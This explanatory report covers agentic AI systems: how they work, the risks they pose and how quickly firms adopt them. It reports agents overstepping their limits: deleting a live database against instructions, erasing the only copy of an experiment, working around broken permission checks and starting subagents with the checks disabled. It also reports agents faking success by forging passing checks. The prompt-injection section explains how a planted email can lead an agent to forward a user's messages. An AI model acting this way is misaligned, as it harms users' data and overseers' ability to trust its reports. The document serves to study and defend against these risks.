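# Agentic AI: how autonomous systems spread, and why their harms can appear quickly

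## What is an agentic AI system, and what does it mean for one to spread?

An agentic AI system, usually called an agent, is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out a series of actions towards a goal. A tool is any outside function that the model can call, such as a web browser, a command line, a database or a payment service. A generative AI system, such as a chatbot, produces text, images or code for a person, who then decides what to do with it. An agent can use the same model, but it sends the model's output to a program that acts on it.

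Companies began to market agents as the next big advance at the end of 2024 (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, 2025). People now use them to write software, gather research, answer customers and process claims. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on what it covers (Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). OpenAI emphasizes the delegated result in its definition ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own method. The software developer Simon Willison thinks engineers have more or less agreed that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Four UK regulators use a broader definition in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from their joint forum, the DRCF. They count any algorithmic service that takes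 in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, including some recommender systems. These differences matter mostly for counting, because a survey with a loose definition will find far more agents than one with a strict definition.

### How an agent works

A person gives the system a goal in ordinary language. A surrounding program, which engineers call scaffolding, passes the goal and a list of available tools to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. The model can only produce text, so to open a file or send a payment, it writes a request to use a particular tool with particular inputs. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or a question for the user, or until it reaches a limit set by the developer, such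 as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by the engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

Schluntz and Zhang distinguish agents from workflows, in which a developer fixes the order of the steps and the model only carries them out. For example, a workflow might always draft an advertisement and then translate it. An agent's sequence of steps is not set until it runs, so agents suit jobs whose length nobody can predict, but nobody can check the whole sequence beforehand.

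Suppose the manager of an online shop types "clear out old customer records". A chatbot might answer with a database command that deletes the records of every customer who has not ordered for three years. The manager reads the command, perhaps notices that this includes customers with open warranty claims, changes it, and then either runs it or doesn't. The manager has decided what "old" means, whether the command matches that meaning, and whether to go ahead.

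If the manager gives the same request to an agent with access to the database, the agent can carry it out. Its first call lists the tables. The second counts the customers whose last order is more than three years old and returns 41,000. The third deletes them. The fourth counts again and returns zero, and the agent reports success. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the manager decided only to make the request. The model chose what "old" meant, and no person read the delete command before it ran. If the command was wrong, the warranty claims are already lost, whereas a chatbot would only have put a bad suggestion on the screen.

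How much the shop loses depends on arrangements outside the model. An agent's permissions are what its accounts, passwords and keys allow it to read, change or delete. With a read-only account, the deletion would have failed. An approval step requires the agent to wait for a person's consent before acting, so the scaffolding could have held the deletion until the manager clicked "yes". An agent's reach is the most damage it could do with its permissions. If the shop's agent logs in with an account that also controls the backups, the backups are within its reach, even though the request had nothing to do with them. A firm can work out an agent's reach before switching it on, without predicting what the model will do.

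An approval step restores a human decision, though often a less careful one than the chatbot's user makes. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) worry that users who have lost interest will rubber-stamp whatever appears. Users can also switch the step off. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that the figure passes 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving everything in advance to watching and stepping in. That seems a fair reading for programming, where a person can usually undo a bad edit.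 Watching would reassure the shop manager less, because a deletion can finish before anyone interrupts it.

### Degrees of agency

Neither system in the shop example is simply an agent or simply not one. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line and instead name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

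- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how. The manager never defined "old" or named a table.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. The deletion took effect as soon as the model requested it.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective, here a count of zero old records.
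- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead. The shop's agent did a little of this when it counted before deleting; an agent that ran the customer database for a year would do much more.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the scale with a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, judges them and writes the notes. A more agentic system does all of this once given a topic, and the user may no longer be able to say which papers count as relevant. Chan and colleagues say factory robots have autonomy without agency, because they work for long stretches without an operator but only in a closed setting and on the intended product. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, produced a similar list after a workshop: complex goals, complex environments, independent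 planning and adaptation, and direct action. By these criteria, a program that breaks into a computer network by itself is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker, even if both have the same technical information.

None of this requires believing that software has intentions or feelings. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI systems have agency in the philosophical sense and prefer to talk about autonomy. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" but insist that people remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring. They also note that agency can emerge from general improvements in a model without anyone intending to build it in, which affects how agents spread. They cite the finding that telling language models to think step by step greatly improved their sequential reasoning, a skill that long tasks need.

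### A scale of autonomy

Autonomy, meaning how much an agent does without a person approving each step, is easier to grade than agency as a whole. Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the well-known levels of driving automation descend from it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts 487 publicly disclosed events into four levels of autonomy, based on what the system did in the event rather than what its maker advertised.

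| Step | What the person still does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Starts each exchange and keeps charge of the task | Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, when researchers showed that a crafted email could make it leak data |
| Approval-gated copilot | Confirms consequential actions | Claude Code on its default settings |
| Semi-autonomous | Hands over a task without approving each command | A coding agent on the Replit platform, which in July 2025 deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing |
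| Fully autonomous | Approves nothing at the time of action | The Remoteli bot of 2022, which chose and published posts in a continuous loop |

The Claude Code entry is an illustration, and the other three are boundary cases from the registry. The Replit incident destroyed real data. The Copilot case was a demonstration of prompt injection, in which an agent follows text planted in material it reads, and nobody documented harm to a customer.

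A posting bot from 2022 stands at the top, above far more capable systems, because the scale measures supervision. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose how much supervision an agent gets regardless of how capable it is. They show this with one agent, whose model and tools stay fixed, and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At their lowest level, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At the middle level, the agent drafts the plan and consults the user about it. One level below the top, it asks only for passwords and sign-offs. At the top, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise steer the agent.

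Authors use these labels differently. Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, which they think nobody should build. The UK regulators' top level is a system that manages resources and improves itself. In March 2026 they called that level largely theoretical and placed most real deployments in the lower to middle part of their range. Kumar and colleagues count dozens of fully autonomous cases. The two findings are compatible because running without human approval for the length of one incident is a much weaker requirement than managing one's own resources.

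### Three senses of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of agents across firms and people, and into tasks with wider permissions. The amount of deliberation involved can vary widely.

Agentic AI spreads in a familiar way when a firm decides to adopt it. In an example from the DRCF paper, the insurer Allianz launched a system of seven specialised agents that gather evidence and work together on claims for spoiled food. A project like this gives the firm a chance to ask what the agents can access or change, who approves a payment and how to switch the system off, though it may answer these questions badly.

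Agents can also enter a firm without any central decision. A supplier can add one to a product the firm already uses through a software update, or an employee can install one and give it their passwords. The firm may then have an agent without anyone having worked out what it can access and do. OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, became popular in 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links it to several security concerns. Its popularity shows that agents can spread without going through a purchasing department, though it doesn't show how many run on company machines. An agent already in use can also change without a central decision, when its user turns off the approval steps or its supplier swaps in a more capable model.

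Finally, agents start other agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a lead agent splits a question into parts and assigns each to a subagent, so that the subagents work in parallel. Feng and colleagues accordingly define an agent's "user" as whoever issues the request, human or AI. Starting subagents is an ordinary product feature, unlike a program copying itself across the internet against its owner's wishes. But it means the number of agents at work can depend on how a model divides up a task. Subagents that only share the lead agent's permissions allow more actions in parallel without increasing total reach, but reach grows too if they can call on services with permissions of their own.

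### The argument that agents could cause sudden harm

Together, these ideas form an argument with three steps: agents act on the world directly, competition spreads them and widens their permissions before people understand them well, and harm then occurs faster than people can respond. Each step is an empirical claim that could be false.

Direct action matters only if agents in real use take consequential steps without a person's consent, and at least some of those steps are hard to undo. The best evidence against this happening comes from Anthropic, which examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. It found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This is reassuring about the typical action, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. The figures also cover only one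 company's traffic around the start of 2026, and Anthropic's own model classified the calls.

The claim about competition holds only if firms adopt agents, or loosen controls on them, sooner than they otherwise would because a rival might get ahead. Rising sales alone don't show this, since sales would also rise if agents were merely useful. Chan and colleagues expected such competitive pressure in 2023. They argued that a more agentic system needs less paid human attention, so whoever deploys it should earn more, and they predicted that "pressure to deploy" would override known weaknesses. They considered whether unreliability would put buyers off and judged that barrier weak. Bengio and colleagues leave more room for delay, noting that institutional habits, the work of fitting AI into existing systems, and cost may all slow adoption.

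The last link in the argument requires serious damage to occur within the response time, which is the time people need to notice a harmful action, decide what to do and stop it. Bengio and colleagues argue that, in general, agent failures can do greater harm because humans have fewer chances to intervene. But an agent can make a thousand mistakes a minute without harming anyone if it runs in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. For speed to lead to serious damage, the agent's reach must also be large, and the damage must persist despite backups, spending limits and automatic cut-offs that work without waiting for a person.

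Larger harms depend on more of the links. Direct action and a slow response are enough for one company to lose a database, with or without competition. The case for a danger to society at large also depends on the claim about competition, because many organisations would have to give agents wide permissions at roughly the same time. It also requires a reason why failures would strike many of them together, or reach something that nobody could restore.

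## How do the risks change when an AI system acts instead of answering?

An agent and a chatbot built on the same model share its weaknesses. Either can misread a request, state something false or overlook an exception. But an agent can act on its mistake, as with the shop's deleted records. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent may also repeat or compound an error before a person notices it.

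### Output that takes effect unread

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) think that AI coding assistants became so popular despite their mistakes because people review each output. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when a person reviews its output but unacceptable when no one does.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, partly on simulated airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A clerk could correct the amount if the agent could only draft refunds, but when the agent has permission to issue them, the customer gets the money and the airline has to ask for it back.

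The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Since the consequences vary so much, an average failure rate can mislead. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time would still get a good average. They found that the newest models broke fewer rules and that most violations were low or moderate in severity. That is encouraging, but a test with 26 customer-service tasks is too small to find a failure that happens once in ten thousand.

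### How errors compound

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would therefore complete all 100 steps of a task successfully about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% at 99.9% reliability.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
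|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), this effect takes agents from reliable performance on short tasks to "near-systematic failure at longer horizons". But the formula assumes that a single error ruins the task and that errors occur independently, and neither is true of real agents.

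The most detailed measurements come from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,518 agent runs on benchmarks for software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and bioinformatics, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Their success depended heavily on feedback from their surroundings. In software engineering, agents failed to catch the error through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but they still solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Agents operating a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because they had less feedback on whether a fix had worked.

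Errors also cluster. In software engineering, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If software agents followed those two rates throughout, about 4.8% of their steps would be wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs (the average length for software) would contain no errors. With the clustering, about 43% would. So for a given error rate, clustering produces more error-free runs than the simple formula predicts and concentrates the errors in the other runs.

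Some of this clustering may only reflect hard tasks, which raise the chance of error at every step. But one error also seems to cause others. When Rahman and colleagues had an AI model classify the mistakes, it attributed 42% of those in the first third of a run to earlier mistakes, and 61% of those in the last third. These included a series of failed commands after an agent wrongly assumed that a program was installed.

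*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, finds mixed evidence that models can correct their reasoning without outside feedback, so agents may not reliably catch their own mistakes. In one comparison of three models, the old GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model only 16.7%, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to correct.

Engineers can build error checking into the system. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that broke a task into the smallest possible pieces, had agents work on one piece at a time, and corrected errors along the way. It finished without a mistake, which would be almost impossible at any ordinary error rate if errors went uncorrected. This shows that errors don't have to ruin a long task, but the method requires a task that somebody can divide into tiny steps beforehand,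 which makes the system closer to a workflow than to an agent.

There is probably no single limit on how many steps agents can manage. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* notes that agents controlling robots or simulated bodies can break down after a few actions, while web agents can stay robust over a similar number.

### When harmless steps add up to harm

An agent can also do damage while completing its task. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent was building a software project when the computer ran out of disk space. It cleared the largest directory, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. The agent then completed the project, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

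Deleting a large directory to free disk space is routine, but it is harmful if no other copy exists. The delete command looks the same either way, which is a problem for the filters that companies developed for chatbots. Those filters examine one output at a time for content that is harmful in itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. Similarly, an agent may be allowed to read a list of customers and to email a supplier, but emailing the list to the supplier is a leak. To catch that, a filter has to track where the data came from as well as where it is going.

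Small deviations can accumulate in the same way. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists minor hallucinations, slightly stretched constraints and noisy tool results as deviations that can build up over many steps into an unsafe outcome. Each decision starts from the situation that earlier ones created, so a later step can follow sensibly from a false premise.

Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs for unsafe actions and found 65, or fewer than three per hundred runs. All were unnecessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. A keyword search missed 77% of them, so finding them required reading the whole run. These were benchmark runs, so the audit shows a weakness rather than actual harm.

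An attacker can exploit the same blind spot by splitting a harmful job into pieces that each look acceptable. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts, who counted the limited defences against such "compositional attacks" on agents among the field's significant gaps.

### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection exploits the way a language model takes in text. The scaffolding combines the developer's rules, the user's request and everything the tools have returned into one long sequence, which the model continues. Developers can label the parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than those of a web page, but the model processes the labels as more text. According to Syed and colleagues, a basic weakness of current models is that they do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted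 text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attack through an email inbox. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Later the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox. When the agent opens the email, the hidden instructions enter the same sequence of text as the user's request, and if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages. The attacker needs no password, because the agent already has the necessary permissions. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If the user had pasted the email into a chatbot without tools, the worst result would have been a strange or misleading summary.

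A user may never find out that an agent has followed an attacker's instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one, a fake marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent's log would show what had happened, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect in practice.

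Attacks succeeded against every model in the competition, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attack, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

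Some newer models resist attacks much better. Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and Anthropic reports that 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in September 2026. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt success rate was 9.2% against the best model from any other developer and between 24% and 53% against most others.

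These rates depend on the attacks as well as the model. In July, the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). The September figure for the same model was 4.8%, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and some test conditions changed.

A determined attacker succeeds far more often. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one worked in 38 of the 40 scenarios. An extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them cut the success rate to 13%, but at least one attempt still worked in 36 scenarios. Without that safeguard, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when Anthropic's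 filters flag a request as risky. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests that it answered itself. This is encouraging for the newer model, but customers use the whole system, including the fallback.

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, since real attackers can rarely practise on their target. None of the attacks worked in 110 web-browsing scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. The attackers had developed those attacks against an older model, though, so the result is weaker evidence about someone who adapts to the new one.

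Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, even as defences improve in specific cases. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. "Impossible" may be too strong, because future models might be designed to keep instructions and data apart. For now, though, a firm that gives an agent both private data and a way to send it out is relying on attacks rarely succeeding, because it has no defence that blocks them all.

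### Situations nobody tested

A payroll program's actions are all in its code, so its programmers have a fair idea of what to test. An agent with an open-ended task can choose actions that nobody anticipated, which lead to situations that nobody tested. Anthropic found examples when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. In rare cases the model worked around broken permission checks, and in very rare cases it started subagents with the checks disabled. These events made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and each time the model was trying to complete the user's task. But a developer can hardly write a test for every way a permission check might break.

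An agent may behave differently when given the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with randomness turned down as far as the models allowed, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Many models also did worse when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", though they coped well with technical faults. Across two years of models, up to mid-2026, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent on a more open-ended benchmark of research tasks. The study covers just two benchmarks, so results may differ for other kinds of work, but its findings suggest that one successful trial is weak evidence that an agent will succeed next time.

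### Fewer points at which a person looks

Syed and colleagues define agentic AI partly by sparse supervision, meaning that people check on the system much less often than it acts. A chatbot's mistake appears in its next answer, where the user may notice it. An agent's early planning mistakes "may only become visible after many irreversible actions", according to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026). For example, if an agent reorganising a company's files misunderstands at the start which folders are archives, a manager who checks at the end of the day could find hundreds of changes based on that mistake.

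The manager may also find nothing wrong. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own. Some agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check.

Other AI models could check the whole run for mistakes, but they aren't yet very good at it. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in only 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained for the purpose did better. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task, success on one benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among attempts works well in a sandbox, where an agent can try something five times and discard four of the results, but it doesn't help with a payment, which goes through before anyone can compare the attempts.

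### Is any of this new?

A sceptic could reply that these are old software problems. Badly written scripts deleted databases long before language models existed. Automated trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Attackers have hidden commands in data for decades, for example by typing database commands into a web form (SQL injection). Engineers have standard safeguards against these problems, including narrow permissions, backups and testing in stages.

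Many of the harms don't require an agent. New York City's official chatbot took no actions, but it gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) concede in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that many of the risks in their survey also arise with chatbots, but they argue that autonomy makes these risks more severe and extends them in "qualitatively new ways".

One way to test the objection is to compare agents first with chatbots and then with ordinary automation, and ask whether each difference is one of kind or only of degree.

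| Feature of agents | Compared with a chatbot | Compared with ordinary automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output takes effect unread | Kind: the chatbot's user has to act | No difference: scripts also run unread |
| Permissions | Kind: a chatbot without tools can change nothing | Degree: open-ended tasks tempt firms to grant wider access |
| Compounding errors | Degree: long conversations also go astray | Degree: faulty data also spreads through ordinary software |
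| Prompt injection | The same weakness, with worse consequences | Kind: the older attacks have a dependable fix |
| Open-ended tasks | Degree: people also ask chatbots unexpected things | Kind: nobody wrote the sequence of actions |
| Few human checks | Degree: users don't always read answers carefully | No difference: automation often runs unattended |

The sceptic is right about much of this. Each feature of agents in the table also appears, at least to some degree, in one or both of the older technologies, and anyone who has managed automated systems will recognise half of them. The case that agents pose new risks rests mainly on prompt injection and open-ended tasks.

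Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Current language models seem to have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data in the same sequence.

Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in an essay for the peace research institute SIPRI, argue that earlier autonomous systems were relatively predictable because they followed a known set of rules, whereas agents built on language models are hard to understand and can respond differently to the same input. Their example of the flash crash complicates this contrast, since trading programs with known rules still produced a result that nobody intended. But an engineer could read one of those programs and work out what it would do with a given input, which nobody can do with an agent.

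Agents act on the world, as ordinary automation does, but they choose their own steps instead of following steps that somebody wrote. A chatbot also makes up its own answers, but it leaves any action to a person. Backups and narrow permissions still work well for agents because they limit the damage from a bad deletion whatever caused it. Code review and testing before release depend on knowing roughly what a program will do, so a firm that relies on them alone will be less protected from an agent's mistakes than it was from those of its older software.

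## How quickly are AI agents being adopted?

Most large companies have now tried AI agents. Far fewer use them widely, and only a minority seem to let them take important actions without a person's approval. These levels of adoption are easy to confuse because surveys use words such as "deployed", "in production" and "scaling" without defining them precisely.

Most figures on the adoption of AI agents come from consultancies and technology vendors, which sell help with agents and benefit if adoption looks common. Government statisticians don't have this incentive, but few of them ask about agents separately from other AI.

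### Firms that have tried agents

The most useful private survey is *The state of AI in 2026*, from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which collected answers from 1,719 people in May and June. It defined agents as "AI systems based on foundation models that act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, which should rule out ordinary chatbots. At organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, about 73% of respondents reported some use of agents, including experiments, compared with 70% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure was just under 60% in both years.

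The consultancy KPMG found much faster growth in 2025, followed by a similar plateau. The share of organisations with at least some agents deployed rose from 11% to 42% in two quarters, according to its *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025). By June 2026 the share was holding above 50%, according to its *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). Large companies rarely adopt new technology that quickly, so part of the jump may come from firms calling their existing software "agents".

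The highest figure comes from Genpact, which sells agent services. In its survey of 2,005 senior decision-makers at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 79% said they had agents in production, meaning in real use. But EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that respondents could count chatbots and copilots, according to Genpact's research lead. The 79% therefore includes some companies with no agents in the sense used here.

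The best official figure is far lower. The UK's technology department, DSIT, commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16% of businesses used some form of AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. Some of the gap between 1% and 79% reflects the year and a half between the surveys and some reflects company size, but the surveys' wording must matter too.

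Other countries' statistics are less informative. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) combines "virtual agents or chat bots" in a single category, and the agency will not start publishing more detailed AI statistics until 2027. In its regular business survey, the US Census Bureau asks about AI in general. The share of businesses that report using AI is an upper limit on the share that knowingly use agents, since any business using agents is using AI.

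The share of firms using any AI limits the share that can be using agents, but estimates of it depend on who answers the survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses about 117,000 responses to the Census survey and finds that 18% of US firms use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) finds that 69% do, based on a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It also notes that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. According to the UK's Office for National Statistics, part of the difference arises because senior executives report whether their firm uses AI anywhere, and because samples with more large firms give higher rates. The Census figure is also weakened by a response rate of around 10%.

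In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Trends that span the change can therefore mislead, because they partly reflect the new wording.

### Firms that use them widely

Large organisations are moving from trials of AI agents to regular use. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share still experimenting or piloting fell from 43% to 33%. The share scaling agents at smaller organisations stayed at about 22%.

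A company that reports "scaling" agents may be doing so in only one department. When McKinsey asked about each business function separately, no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. IT had the highest share, followed by knowledge management and software engineering. Similarly, only 20% of respondents to Genpact's survey said they used agents broadly and consistently across functions, about a quarter as many as had them in production. These figures for wide use are low even though both companies have reasons to exaggerate adoption.

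Use of AI in general is also shallow. The ONS found that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, but only 10% of those used it extensively. In the United States, 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, according to Bonney and colleagues. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

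However, the 1.5 hours is weaker evidence about agents than it looks. An hour with a chatbot is an hour of use, but a person can spend five minutes giving an agent a task that takes it all afternoon. As agents take on longer tasks, the time people spend with AI will become a worse measure of how much work it does.

### Firms that let agents act without approval

The technology news site VentureBeat asked whether organisations let agents change production systems, the ones that customers and staff rely on, after automated tests but without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said their organisation either allowed this or was building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July.

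The 56% is made up of 32% that already allowed such changes, though only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were working towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

A swing that large in one month is hard to believe. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who had chosen to take part, and only 140 people answered in August. Plumb found a similar fall, from 88% to 61%, among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, so the different mix of job titles can't explain all of the swing. But the survey is stronger evidence of hesitancy at many firms than of a sudden change of mind. Firms have some reason to hesitate. Among organisations that test agents and other AI features before release, 61% reported at least one in the past year that passed the tests and then caused a failure customers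 could see.

Other surveys used different questions about autonomy. The research company Gartner (2025) asked about agents that need no human oversight, and Genpact's *Autonomy Requires Trust in AI* reports how much autonomy executives were comfortable with. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, worked on two more surveys, which EconoTimes covered in *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) and *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

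| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, early 2025 | UK businesses that use AI | No human input into or checking of AI output | 2% |
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 360 managers of business software | Considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight | 15% |
| Genpact, published April 2026 | 545 senior executives | Comfortable with agents having broad autonomy, or autonomy within one domain | 22% |
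| IBM, in EconoTimes, April–June 2026 | 1,667 executives responsible for AI | Agents can start and complete tasks that span workflows | 48% |
| Plumb, August 2026 | Organisations with autonomous agents, from a sample of 140 | Some low-risk production changes already go ahead without human review | 32% |
| EY, in EconoTimes, published December 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | Agents can make or approve material decisions | 41% |

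The later surveys give higher figures, but they don't establish a trend because each measured something different. An agent that completes a task across several workflows, as in IBM's question, might still stop for approval at every payment. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another survey, in which over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. That might mean anything from sending reminders to moving money.

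EY's result is the most worrying. In its survey, 41% of respondents let agents make or approve material decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. EY advises companies on such controls, so it benefits from finding a shortage, and respondents may disagree about which decisions are "material". But even if the true share were half of 41%, it would be more than three times the 6% with those controls.

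Among Canadian businesses that use AI, the share with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7% between spring 2025 and spring 2026, according to Statistics Canada. AI use also grew, so the share of all businesses with these systems rose from about 0.7% to 2.6%. These figures are only a hint of how quickly agents are being adopted, because some of the systems may be simple scoring tools and the survey doesn't record whether a person signs off on their decisions.

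Usage logs are better evidence than these surveys because they record what people did. In Anthropic's logs, experienced programmers often let the agent run without approving each action, so managers may underestimate how much autonomy agents have. For example, an executive can truthfully report that company policy requires human review when the programmers have switched that review off.

### Why agents can spread quickly

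A company that buys an industrial robot has to order the machine, clear floor space and train operators. A customer usually needs no new hardware to use an AI agent, because the model runs in its provider's data centre. The customer needs an account, some scaffolding and passwords or keys.

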